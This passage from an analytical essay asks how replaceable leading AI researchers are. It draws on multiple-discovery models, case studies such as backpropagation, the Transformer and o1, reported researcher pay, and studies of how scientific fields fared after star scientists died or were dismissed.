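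These rates are far below Potter's 38 percent, probably because most papers are unimportant and Potter looked only at famous inventions. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) collected 12,564 influential papers that had largely displaced their own most-cited reference, so that later work cited the new paper instead. They counted papers that displaced the same reference as one multiple discovery. Their data had many more discoveries with a large number of finders than the simplest form of Simonton's model predicts, as did Merton's and Simonton's own lists. This is apparently because a few problems attract many researchers while most attract hardly any.

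Li and colleagues still see their results as support for Merton, but their measure of independent discovery is generous. One of their examples is the discovery of the double helix of DNA by Watson and Crick and by Franklin and Gosling, even though Watson and Crick had seen Franklin's X-ray data.

### The cost of one missing person

Suppose that an average of λ people would find a result independently during some period if news of it never spread. In the simplest version of Simonton's model, the number of finders follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k finders is

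P(k) = λ^k · e^(−λ) / k!

The chance that nobody finds the result is then e^(−λ). If λ is 3, that is 5 percent. Without a researcher who supplies 30 percent of the expected finds, λ falls to 2.1 and the chance rises to 12 percent. Losing almost a third of the expected finds therefore lowers the chance that someone finds the result only from 95 to 88 percent.

For most AI research, the length of the wait matters more. If discoveries occur at random at an average rate of r a year, the average wait for the first one is 1/r years. If losing the researcher lowers the rate from 1 a year to 0.7, the average wait rises from 12 months to about 17, a delay of about 5 months.

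That average combines two outcomes. In 70 percent of cases, a rival would have been first anyway, so losing the researcher causes no delay. In the other 30 percent, the researcher would have been first, and the field has to wait another 17 months on average for someone else. Thirty percent of 17 months is about 5 months, which is the delay a government should expect if it removes a researcher in advance. A historian who asks how long the field would have waited without the actual discoverer should answer 17 months.

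A lack of known duplicates is poor evidence that a discoverer was irreplaceable. *Busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) points out that a second proof counts as independent only if it arrives before news of the first has spread. Suppose rivals would find a given result at a rate of once a year, and news of the first find takes a month to reach them. The chance of a second independent find is then 1 − e^(−1/12), or 8 percent. The other 92 percent of discoveries would have a single discoverer, even though rivals would have made them about a year later on average.

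The model overestimates the chance that someone else would have found a result if problems differ as much as Li and colleagues' data suggest. Suppose that λ is 5.9 for half of all problems and 0.1 for the other half. The average is still 3, but the chance that nobody finds a given result rises from 5 percent to 45 percent. Nearly all the missing results come from the neglected half, where λ is 0.1. Estimating the delay for a particular AI method therefore requires knowing which kind of problem it solved.

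### Backpropagation

Backpropagation is the best-known multiple discovery in AI. It works backwards from the error at a neural network's output to compute, in one pass, which way to adjust every parameter.

| Who | Date | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Seppo Linnainmaa, Helsinki | 1970 | The general algorithm, in a master's thesis on rounding errors, with no neural networks |
| Paul Werbos, Harvard | 1974 | A version in a doctoral thesis on predicting social systems, and a published application to neural networks in 1982 |
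| David Parker, Stanford | 1982 | An invention report, followed by a technical report in 1985 |
| Yann LeCun, Paris | 1985 | A closely related procedure, in a French conference paper |
| David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | 1986 | An article in *Nature* showing that networks trained this way learn useful internal features |

There is good evidence that these people found the method independently. They worked in different fields, and one of them published in French. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams acknowledged in their article that Parker and LeCun had found variants on their own. Kuhn's objection applies to Linnainmaa, who had the mathematics but wasn't trying to make anything learn. Even excluding him, at least three other people had reached the method by 1985, so the absence of the 1986 team would not have delayed the idea itself.

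Linnainmaa's and Werbos's versions of backpropagation existed for more than a decade with little effect on neural network research. The 1986 article by Rumelhart and his colleagues had a large effect because it showed clearly what the method could do. Merton observed that scientists often ignore a discovery until someone makes it again, so duplicates raise the chance that anyone notices. Without Rumelhart and his colleagues, researchers might have taken a few more years to adopt backpropagation. It is hard to tell whether that delay would still have mattered in 2012, when AlexNet made neural networks the leading method for recognising images. Shortages of data and computing power had held the field back for much of the time in between.

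### Two near-ties

A variational autoencoder is a network that compresses data into a random code and learns to rebuild the data from it, so that it can also generate new examples. Backpropagation can't pass an error back through a random draw, so the method draws the randomness separately and feeds it in as an extra input. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling in Amsterdam posted this method on December 20, 2013. Danilo Rezende, Shakir Mohamed and Daan Wierstra at DeepMind posted theirs on January 16, 2014.

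It would have been hard to copy the work, run the experiments and write the paper in 27 days, and Kingma and Welling later wrote that the other team had worked independently. This makes it one of the clearest cases of independent discovery. The absence of either team would have delayed the field by less than a month.

Residual networks are a less clear case. Very deep networks used to be hard to train because the error signal degraded on its way back through the layers. In May 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber published highway networks, in which learned gates control how much information skips past each layer. In December 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft published residual networks, which drop the gates and add each layer's input to its output. Their networks had up to 152 layers and won that year's ImageNet competition in image recognition.

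Kaiming He and colleagues described highway networks as concurrent work, but the highway networks paper appeared seven months before theirs, which was long enough to learn from it. The difference between the designs is important, because their simpler, gateless version worked better at great depth and leading models still use it. But anyone who experimented with highway networks could have tried removing the gates. A delay of more than a year or so is therefore unlikely, even if the Microsoft team had depended entirely on the earlier paper.

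Several people can find a result at almost the same time, yet years later than it could have been found. Whitty describes three independent proofs of one theorem in algebra that appeared around 2003. All three relied on a classification from 1987, so their main ingredient had been available for 16 years.

### How much o1 gave away

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5. Both companies published reports on how they had trained their models. The reports came out on the same day, so neither company could have copied the other's, but both had known about o1 for 130 days.

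In its announcement, OpenAI said that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason in a long chain of text, and showed that accuracy kept rising with more of this training and with more time to think. Companies that had been unsure whether to spend a large budget on the idea now had evidence that it worked. OpenAI did not publish the training data, the rewards or the algorithm, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

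Rivals still had to find a method that worked, and many outsiders guessed wrong. Popular guesses included searching through a tree of possible solutions and using a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported that both had failed when it tried them, but that rewarding correct final answers worked well. Moonshot also used neither. So the two companies independently reached a similar method that the announcement hadn't described.

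DeepSeek was also already working in this direction. In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1, it published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1, along with results on math problems. The o1 announcement probably had more effect on how much DeepSeek spent and how fast it moved than on what it tried.

If OpenAI had never found the method, the delay would probably have been longer than 130 days, because its rivals would have had no proof that the method worked. The 130-day gap also understates OpenAI's lead. Reuters reported in November 2023 on an internal project called Q*, which later became the work behind o1. If Q* already contained the main idea, OpenAI was at least 14 months ahead of the published alternatives. Internal records from DeepSeek and Moonshot dated before September 12, 2024 would show how close they were to finding the method without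 OpenAI's hint, but neither company has released any.

### The Transformer

The Transformer is harder to judge because no other team is known to have had it, but its parts were public. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio added attention to a translation program, which let it draw on any word of the original sentence while writing each word of the translation. The program still processed words one after another. In 2016 a team at Google used attention without the word-by-word processing for a narrower task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In May 2017 researchers at Facebook published a translation model that processed all positions in parallel using convolutions, an operation borrowed from image recognition. Eight researchers at Google posted the Transformer paper five weeks later.

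By then at least two large companies were trying to replace sequential processing because it made poor use of parallel chips. Facebook's model used attention as well, but relied on convolutions to combine information from nearby words. Nobody knows whether convolutions would have scaled nearly as well, or how soon Facebook's researchers would have tried removing them.

Events at Google suggest that the timing of the transformer depended partly on luck. Steven Levy reports in *Wired* (2024) that Jakob Uszkoreit promoted attention without recurrence while many colleagues doubted it, as did his father, a well-known computational linguist. Noam Shazeer joined the project after overhearing the others discuss it in a corridor. He then rewrote much of the code, and his version performed far better. If he had not overheard that conversation, the team might have published a weaker model, or published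 later.

Forethought argues that such luck matters less as computing power grows. Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale, even an awful implementation in 2026 might still be 100 times better than an LSTM, if not 1,000 times. Researchers wouldn't need much taste to notice that. At small scale, a good new method can easily lose to an old one that people have spent years tuning.

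Gundlach and colleagues' measurements allow a rough estimate of how quickly growing compute would reveal the advantage of a badly built Transformer. If it wasted nine tenths of its compute at every scale, it would be slightly worse than a good LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations, and a sensible researcher might abandon it. At 10¹⁸ operations, it would be nearly 8 times as efficient as the LSTM. The compute used for notable models grows a thousandfold in about five years, so a tenfold handicap would hide the discovery for only about five years.

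This argument is about noticing a good idea, but someone still has to try it. It seems likely that someone would have tried the Transformer. Attention was already standard in translation by 2017, and a researcher could get most of the way to a Transformer by deleting the recurrent part of an existing model. Researchers routinely delete parts of a model to see what each contributes. Bigger computers would help much less with an idea that requires adding something nobody has thought of.

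A more serious objection is that compute might not have grown as fast without the Transformer. Companies spent so much on language models partly because Transformers kept improving with scale and could use thousands of chips at once. LSTMs did neither as well. With weaker returns, budgets would have risen more slowly, and a poor version of the Transformer would have taken longer to become impressive. But companies were already buying these chips for image recognition and other uses, so they would still have wanted designs that ran in parallel. A delay of a year or two seems more plausible than a decade, although no evidence rules out five years.

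### An error that stood for 26 months

A large improvement can go unfound for years, at least in public. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing compute between parameters and text in January 2020, and it stood until DeepMind's Chinchilla paper corrected it in March 2022. Meanwhile, several well-funded companies trained models that were much too large for their data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, when the later rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter implies 3.5 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, on 300 billion tokens, and then beat it with Chinchilla, which used the same compute but had a quarter of the parameters and trained on over four times as much text.

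Finding the error required no new concept. DeepMind traced it partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the adjustments shrinks during training. Many engineers could have spotted that the 2020 experiments used the same schedule for runs of different lengths, which made the short runs look worse than they should have.

The question seemed settled, which is probably one reason nobody published a correction sooner. Researchers compete to solve known open problems, but they tend to move on once a respected team publishes an answer. In the Poisson model, the 2020 paper lowered the rate at which people would find the right answer. Shared information usually makes independent discoveries look more common than they are, but here it probably made them rarer.

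Testing the rule was also expensive, since DeepMind trained more than 400 models to do it. Forethought estimates that the two rules perform about equally at 10²⁰ operations, and that the new one gives a gain of 10× or more at the frontier. Most academics worked at scales where they had no reason to complain about the old rule. Whitty suggests that heavy machinery in mathematics similarly makes simultaneous proofs unlikely, because only a small and well-coordinated group can use it.

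Rising compute did help, though not quickly, as each larger model wasted more until a careful check was worthwhile. The counterfactual delay would run from March 2022 until someone else published the correction, so it is not the same as the 26 months. Another company may already have known about the correction and not published it.

### Which results would come late

Discoveries are delayed less when many teams are working on the same problem. Clancy reports that the protein structures most likely to earn citations attract many more teams, with the busiest group of proteins receiving almost 50 times as many submissions as the median one. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year of being found by someone else, it has a 12 percent chance of going unpublished for 20 years, compared with more than half for an ordinary paper. Leading AI companies devote far more people and money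 to lowering loss or raising benchmark scores than biologists devote to any protein. When the ingredients are public and a small experiment is enough to test the idea, as with the variational autoencoder, someone else would probably find it within weeks or months.

Clancy thinks the discoveries that others might not have made are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people look for them. Potter doubts that this is a large risk. Duplicates were common in Potter's sample, even though it included inventions such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later. However, the sample contains only inventions that became famous, so it can't include any that nobody has found yet. Lemley adds that true one-off inventions often come from an accident or an experimental mistake, which a rival has no particular reason to repeat.

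In AI, long delays are most likely when a result contradicts a widely held belief and only a few companies can afford to test it. Both conditions held for Chinchilla and for the early bet that a much larger language model would be worth its cost. Before GPT-3, many people could in principle have trained a bigger model, but few controlled enough chips and believed in the idea strongly enough to try. In such cases, the person who is hard to replace may be the one who approves the budget.

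Secrecy could lengthen delays for ordinary improvements too. If OpenAI had used o1 internally and announced nothing, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have had to take the same risk without knowing that the approach had worked. More teams would then rediscover what others had already found, and outsiders would see fewer of these duplicate discoveries.

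## How unequal researchers are, and what their pay shows

A few scientists publish far more than the rest. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with n papers is roughly proportional to 1/n², a pattern now called Lotka's law. For every 100 authors in a field who publish one paper, about 25 publish two, 11 publish three and one publishes ten. If nobody writes more than ten, that makes 155 authors and 294 papers. The 13 authors with five or more papers, 8 percent of the total, write 30 percent of the papers.

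The exponent varies between fields, and sometimes a different curve fits better. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) compares several curves and finds that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, fits best. The inequality is large on either curve. *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (Shockley, 1957) found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. Zener (1968) reported that more than a third of the staff in a typical laboratory of the kind Shockley studied published nothing in four years.

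These counts don't show that the most prolific researchers are indispensable. A paper counts for everyone who signs it, and the head of a laboratory may sign every paper the laboratory produces. Even a perfect record of who found each result would leave out other people who were about to find it.

### Do minor contributors matter?

In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that, at least in physics, the best research does not rest on a large mass of ordinary work. They were disputing an idea named after the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset, who wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to "fabulously mediocre" people. The Coles took the most-cited paper by each of 84 physicists and checked whose work it cited. According to a review by the blog Nintil, 60 percent of the citations went to researchers at nine leading departments, which employed 21 percent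 of physicists. The Coles tentatively concluded that physics could train far fewer people without slowing down.

*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* (Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff, 2010) reports a similar result from a much larger test, which covered papers published in 2003 in more than 6,500 journals. In every field, highly cited papers cited earlier highly cited work more than ordinary papers did. The difference was smaller in the physical sciences, which included computer science, than in the life sciences. Fame doesn't seem to explain the result, because the result also held for references to papers from the year before, before anyone could know which would become famous.

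But citations are a poor record of what researchers depend on. In *Secondary and Tertiary Citing*, Hoerman and Nowicke (1995) traced errors that spread from one reference list to the next in the literature on the Ortega hypothesis itself, which suggests that some authors cite papers they haven't looked at. Bornmann and his colleagues also acknowledge that top papers cite much medium-impact work, and that nobody knows whether those papers would have been possible without it.

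The Coles answered that minor contributors are easier to replace. In their example, few people could have done the work of the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, but many could have done the work of someone he cited once. The claim about the cited researcher is plausible, but the claim about Gell-Mann is an assumption. He is also an awkward example, because George Zweig and Gell-Mann independently proposed quarks in the same year, 1964.

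Stephen Cole later changed his mind about shrinking science. American universities hired more and more new physicists during the 1960s and then cut back. As Nintil recounts, Cole and Meyer found in 1985 that the share of new hires who went on to do well-cited work hardly changed. If talent were limited to a small elite who would become physicists anyway, that share should have fallen during the expansion and risen during the cuts. So hiring fewer people meant getting fewer good ones. About 45 percent of the physicists hired from 1963 to 1965 received no citations over 11 years, but universities can't avoid hiring such people if they can't tell in advance who they will be.

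### Who writes the leading AI papers

Publication output is unequal in computing, as it is in other fields. *Cultural Differences and Perverse Incentives in Science Create a Bad Mix* (2025) reports Gini indexes mostly between 0.60 and 0.78 for authors at selected computing conferences. An index of 0 would mean that all authors published the same number of papers, and an index near 1 would mean that one author wrote almost all of them.

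The AI elite is harder to identify. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, made three lists of the top 100 AI researchers in the United States from 2010 to 2021, ranking them by number of papers, by citations and by h-index, which combines the two. The lists contained 217 different people out of a possible 300, so a researcher's place in the elite depends heavily on the measure. Ten universities and companies employed 62 percent of these researchers. About 74 percent held university posts, but the most-cited researchers were more likely than the others to work at companies.

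A well-cited paper may also owe its success to the whole team. *Beyond Content* (2025) finds that papers at top AI conferences tend to get more citations when their authors are better connected as a group, and argues against judging papers by their star authors. This is only a correlation, though, and stars may be the reason a team is well connected.

Papers have become less informative about leading models, because companies publish fewer of their methods and credit very large teams. DeepSeek's report on its V4 model lists nearly 300 authors, according to *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂* (万, 2026). An outsider can't tell from such a list whether five people or a hundred had the important ideas.

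### How many people can build a frontier model?

Brookings' *Researchers United?* gives a common kind of estimate, that "maybe 100 people in the world" know how to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The venture capitalist who wrote the essay heard the number from an unnamed AI technologist and adds that it has since grown. In May 2025, eight sources gave Reuters estimates of the number of elite researchers, ranging from a few dozen to around a thousand, according to a reprint in Gulf Times. For China, a recruiter quoted in 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂* says about 200 people could lead a large pretraining effort.

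All of these are impressions, and none comes with a list of names or a test for who counts. The sources may also be describing different skills, such as leading a training run, contributing a necessary part of it, or inventing a better method. Many more people can probably contribute a necessary part than invent a better method. Recruiters also have a reason to stress scarcity, since they earn their living from it.

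The estimates may reflect the number of jobs more than the supply of talent. A different recruiter, in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026), estimates that about a dozen Chinese companies can sustain heavy pretraining. Two hundred leaders at a dozen companies is about 17 each, roughly the number of senior research posts one would expect at a company. People learn to run training on 10,000 chips by doing it, and hardly anyone outside these companies has that many chips. If twice as many companies could afford such runs, more people would probably have the experience within a few years.

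### What companies have offered

Most published figures on pay come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters, Bloomberg or *The Wall Street Journal*. Other outlets then repeat them, including Oneindia, Gizmodo and DeepLearning.AI's newsletter (*Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*). In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里。*, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) traces the history of the most disputed figure, a $100 million signing bonus from Meta.

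| Who | Reported pay | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top OpenAI researchers, 2025 | Over $10 million a year | Gulf Times, from Reuters | Anonymous sources |
| Top Google DeepMind researchers, 2025 | Offers of $20 million a year | Gulf Times, from Reuters | Google declined to comment |
| Researchers whom Meta approached, 2025 | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | 宁明亮Seerning | Meta denies it |
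| Ruoming Pang, who left Apple for Meta | Hundreds of millions of dollars over several years | *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, from Bloomberg | Apple chose not to make a counter-offer |
| Matt Deitke, who joined Meta | $250 million, after he refused $125 million | Oneindia | Meta says such packages depend on its share price |
| Andrew Tulloch, whom Meta wanted to hire | Up to $1.5 billion over six years | Gizmodo, from *The Wall Street Journal* | Meta calls the report "inaccurate and ridiculous" |
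| Top specialists in China, 2026 | Up to 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year | ChinaTechNews | From another Chinese outlet |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that Meta was making offers to his staff. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed the offers and called them quite cheap compared with the value these companies create. Meta's spokesman denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that Meta's chief technology officer and the people concerned also denied the bonus. These accounts would be compatible if $100 million was the total value of some packages over several years.

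There is no evidence that anyone received $1.5 billion. *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that Tulloch turned the offer down, joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed amount, and told colleagues in September 2026 that he was leaving. The smaller figures are more reliable. The Reuters report puts average pay for top engineers at large technology companies at $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in shares, so DeepMind's $20 million offers were about 37 times that total. In July 2026, *Meta内部“K型分裂”加剧* (杨, 2026) still described nine-figure packages for Meta's leading AI staff, along with up to $500,000 in extra shares for some employees to stay.

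### The superstar effect

Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that pay runs from about $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a star. Stars could earn this much more without being hundreds of times better. The economist Sherwin Rosen showed that small differences in ability can produce huge differences in pay if one person's work can reach a very large market and a larger quantity of slightly worse work is a poor substitute for the best.

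Music meets both conditions. A song can reach any number of listeners without extra effort from the singer, and two concerts by a listener's second-favourite singer don't make up for missing one by their favourite. Epoch AI estimates that Taylor Swift earned $60–70 million from Spotify in 2025, while several other extremely popular singers earned $5–25 million, although few people would call her several times better. By contrast, a truck driver can serve only one customer at a time. An American truck driver at the 90th percentile earns 1.4 times the median, compared with 4.2 times for actors.

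AI research seems to meet the conditions as well. An improvement to one model reaches everyone who uses it, which in ChatGPT's case is almost a billion people. More researchers are a poor substitute for better ones, because chips limit the number of experiments. Epoch AI imagines a company that can run ten large experiments at a time. A star learns something useful from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers hardly helps, because they all learn the same two things. To collect 12 useful results, the company needs four rounds of experiments with the star, or six with only very good researchers.

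The example depends on that overlap. Suppose instead that each very good researcher has an independent 20 percent chance of learning from any given experiment. Two of them together would then learn from 10 × (1 − 0.8²) = 3.6 experiments on average, which is more than the star. Colleagues who trained in the same places and read the same results probably do overlap a lot, but the size of the overlap matters as much as the star's talent. (Epoch AI also points to a model of research as apple-picking, in which each extra researcher of the same quality adds less.)

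Even when hiring more people doesn't help, the gap in pay can be far larger than the gap in ability. Suppose a company needs one person to choose its large experiments. It gains $1 billion a year with the best candidate and $900 million with the second best. Many people are as good as the second candidate, so competition among them keeps their pay at $1 million. The company should be willing to pay the best candidate up to $101 million, and it will have to pay nearly that much if a rival has the same need. The best candidate then earns about 100 times as much as the second for producing 11 percent more.

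Pay can also hide a large gap in ability. If only one company had enough chips to make use of the best candidate, nobody would bid against it, and it might hire that person for little more than $1 million. Rising pay may therefore only mean that more companies have the money and chips to compete.

### What else the money buys

Some of the pay is for information. A researcher who has spent years at a leading company remembers the results of experiments that its rivals haven't run, including the failures. This knowledge, which Chinese researchers call a recipe, includes the size of the model, the mixture of data, the order of training and many small tricks. 智能涌现 reports that a single full experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan, or more than 100 million, so a hire who prevents one wasted run may save the company several years of their salary. A researcher can therefore be worth very high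 pay without having unusual judgement. The information loses value as it spreads or goes out of date.

Many star researchers are also managers. Noam Brown of OpenAI, Epoch AI's example of a researcher who is hard to replace, has described himself as a manager. Some of such a person's value comes from making other people more productive, and a good manager with less research talent might do that equally well.

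A company may also pay to keep someone away from its rivals. The Independent observed of the offer to Tulloch that even if the right hire costs more than a billion dollars, at least nobody else in the industry can have him. 宁明亮Seerning argues that buyers set the price by asking how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. In that account, the premium goes to whichever skill is scarcest at the moment, and it will shift to another skill if the bottleneck changes, even if the people who had been earning it are as able as before.

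A race between AI companies pushes researchers' pay higher. If the winner stands to gain trillions of dollars, a slightly better chance of winning justifies an enormous salary. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster, with almost no benefit to society. It adds that the companies may be wrong about how much researcher quality matters.

### The case for very large differences in ability

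The differences between researchers could still be large. The best argument that they are is that research requires many skills, and weakness in one makes the others less useful. Someone who chooses excellent problems but misreads the results will discover little. In such cases the effects of the skills multiply, which is how Zener explains Shockley's findings. *Leaky Pipelines*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, explains more generally that adding many independent quantities gives a bell curve, while multiplying them gives a log-normal distribution with a few extreme values.

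Suppose research takes six skills, and a researcher's productivity is the product of all six. Someone 50 percent better than a colleague at each skill would be 1.5⁶, or about 11, times as productive, and someone twice as good at each would be 64 times as productive. A 100-fold difference would therefore require being only a little more than twice as good at each skill, not superhuman at any of them.

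At least one task in AI research seems to require one person to have several skills. Some researchers are known for "yolo runs", in which they change many parts of a model in a single expensive training run, relying on intuition instead of testing each change. If the run fails, it may be very hard to find out why. A committee might not be able to make such runs succeed at all, and a researcher who can do so reliably might save a company months.

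However, the multiplication applies most directly to people who work alone. In a company that divides the work, if one person is 50 percent better at three of the six skills and a second is 50 percent better at the other three, the two can match the researcher who is 11 times as productive, as long as they cooperate well. Shockley's fifty-fold differences also include the effects of assistants, equipment and reputation, which successful researchers tend to accumulate.

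There is little direct evidence on research taste. The expert groups in Wen and colleagues' test did no better than chance at choosing between AI ideas, but they had to answer quickly. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality and notes that METR's test of research engineering consists of small, isolated tasks. Some good researchers are probably several times as productive as others, since output varies widely in every field anyone has measured. A 100-fold difference between people who already work at leading companies is possible, but salaries are not good evidence for it.

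### Worth a fortune to one company

When Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with three senior colleagues in August 2026, Alphabet's market value fell by more than a trillion yuan, according to 万. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called keeping his team together the company's biggest risk. Both are evidence that researchers matter a great deal to their employers, but competitors often gain when those researchers leave.

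Suppose that five companies each run Epoch AI's rounds of ten experiments, and each employs a star who learns the same three things from each round. If one star retires, that company learns two things instead of three and falls behind by a third, but the field still learns all three from the other four companies. If there were only one star, nobody else would find the third result in that round, so the star's retirement would slow the whole field. The salary could be equally high in both cases. Even if the stars were only "maybe 100 people", each would have dozens of potential substitutes.

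If the star changes employers instead of retiring, the new company gains one result per round and the old one loses one. The gap between them shifts by two results per round, which may be worth an enormous sum to the new company, but the total number of results stays the same.

A researcher's move can even help the field by spreading what they know. 智能涌现 reports that Zhou Chang, who had worked on multimodal pretraining at Alibaba, joined ByteDance in 2024 for a package of over ten million yuan a year. The article credits him with quick progress there that became the basis of Seedance, ByteDance's video model. Alibaba lost a valuable employee, but its methods probably reached more people than if he had stayed. However, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* points out that frequent departures interrupt projects and break up teams that have learned to work together. Whether a given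 move speeds up the field depends on which effect is larger, and the salary doesn't show that either.

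## What happens to a field when leading researchers leave

Sudden deaths and political purges are better evidence than salaries of how much a field depends on its leading researchers. When a researcher changes jobs and the old project slows, it is hard to tell whether the departure caused the slowdown or resulted from it. A fatal heart attack is unrelated to how the research was going. Economists have therefore used deaths, dismissals, a wave of emigration and a world war to compare scientists who lost a colleague with similar scientists who did not.

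### Losing a co-author or a supervisor

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 life scientists, from roughly the top 5 percent of their profession, who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003 while aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They followed 5,267 of these scientists' co-authors at American medical schools, and matched almost all of them with a researcher whose career had been similar until the death but whose own star co-author was still alive. After the death, the co-authors' output, weighted by the standing of the journals, fell by 8.2 percent relative to the matched group. The fall was smaller but still measurable when papers written with the star were excluded. The decline took three or four years to become clear and showed no sign of reversing.

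Interrupted projects can't explain most of the co-authors' losses, because the average co-author had not published with the star for nine years. Access to funding doesn't seem to explain them either, since co-authors of stars who sat on grant panels lost no more than other co-authors. Co-authors who worked on topics close to the star's lost the most, which suggests that the losses came from no longer having the star's ideas.

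The average star had 47 co-authors. If each co-author's output fell by 5 to 8 percent, the range that Azoulay and his colleagues give, the total loss equaled the output of 2.4 to 3.8 average co-authors. The stars themselves had published only about 1.6 times as many papers as an average co-author, so by this rough calculation a star contributed more through other people than directly.

The economist Fabian Waldinger found larger effects in Germany, where the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and "politically unreliable" scholars in April 1933. His working paper *Peer effects in science* (2009) covers every physicist, chemist and mathematician at German universities from 1925 to 1938. Losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13 percent in physics and 16.5 percent in chemistry, relative to scientists who lost nobody.

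Losing professors also hurt PhD students. About 18 percent of Germany's mathematics professors lost their posts in 1933 and 1934. Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians, while some departments lost none. *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) used this variation to estimate the effect on PhD students. When the quality of a department's faculty, measured by citations, fell by one standard deviation (a typical gap between departments), its students became 13 percentage points less likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 percentage points less likely ever to become a full professor. They also received 6.3 fewer citations over their lifetimes, compared with an average of about 11 per student.

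### Departments and bombed buildings

In the published version of *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger found no effect on the output of scientists who had merely worked in the same department as the dismissed professors, even when those professors were very good.

The departments themselves did much worse. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared the dismissals with the bombing of universities in the Second World War. When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. When bombs destroyed 10 percent of its facilities, its output fell by only 0.05 standard deviations and later recovered.

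These findings are compatible because the scientists who stayed could work as well as before while the department produced less, having lost some of its best people without replacing them with equally good ones. Waldinger found that losing a star did much more damage than losing an ordinary scientist, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that loses a star therefore misses out on some of the people it would have hired over the following decades.

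The comparison with bombing is less informative about specialised equipment. *The returns to physical capital* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) points out that universities can easily replace ordinary laboratories and basic instruments because suppliers sell them to anyone. An AI company that lost its chips during a shortage might recover much more slowly than a bombed chemistry department.

A lasting loss to a department also need not be a loss to the field. More of the dismissed mathematicians eventually settled in the United States than anywhere else, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant, who continued working there. Comparing German departments shows how much Göttingen lost, but not whether mathematics as a whole lost anything, because American universities gained much of what Göttingen lost.

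### Outsiders move in

Measuring what happens to a field requires counting everyone's work in it, including work by people who never met the star. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) did this for 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003. For each paper from a star's last five years as head of a laboratory, a program collected other papers on very similar topics, whoever wrote them. This produced 3,076 small subfields, with about 76 earlier papers each. The economists compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living stars. Those papers had appeared in the same journals and years as the deceased stars' papers and had similar numbers of citations.

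After a star researcher died, their former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Because collaborators had written only about 11 percent of the papers, their decline reduced the subfield's output by roughly 2 percent, while the increase from everyone else added almost 8 percent. The direct estimate of the overall change is a rise of 5.2 percent, with a margin of error from about zero to 11 percent. By the fifth year, the extra papers from everyone else fully offset the collaborators' decline.

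The newcomers also did good work. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 percent in biomedicine rose by 38 percent, while the number of rarely cited ones hardly changed. Most of the newcomers came from other fields and built on different literature, rarely citing the star. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. They found little sign that stars had used control over grants or journals to keep people out, although fewer outsiders entered fields where the star's close collaborators still had such control.

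A safer conclusion is that these fields kept progressing but changed direction, not that they were better off without their stars. The 5.2 percent excludes the star's own papers, both before and after the death, so it leaves out the most obvious loss. Citations also can't show whether the new direction was better than the one the star would have taken.

The economists warn against applying the result to fields where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work, as in particle physics. Training leading AI models is such a field. Entering frontier pretraining requires a great many chips, whereas a biologist can enter a new subfield with an ordinary grant. The people best placed to take over from a lost AI researcher already work at the same company or at one of a few rivals, so fewer outsiders might enter. But those people could take over in less than five years, since they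 wouldn't have to learn a new field or apply for grants.

### Soviet arrivals and wartime isolation

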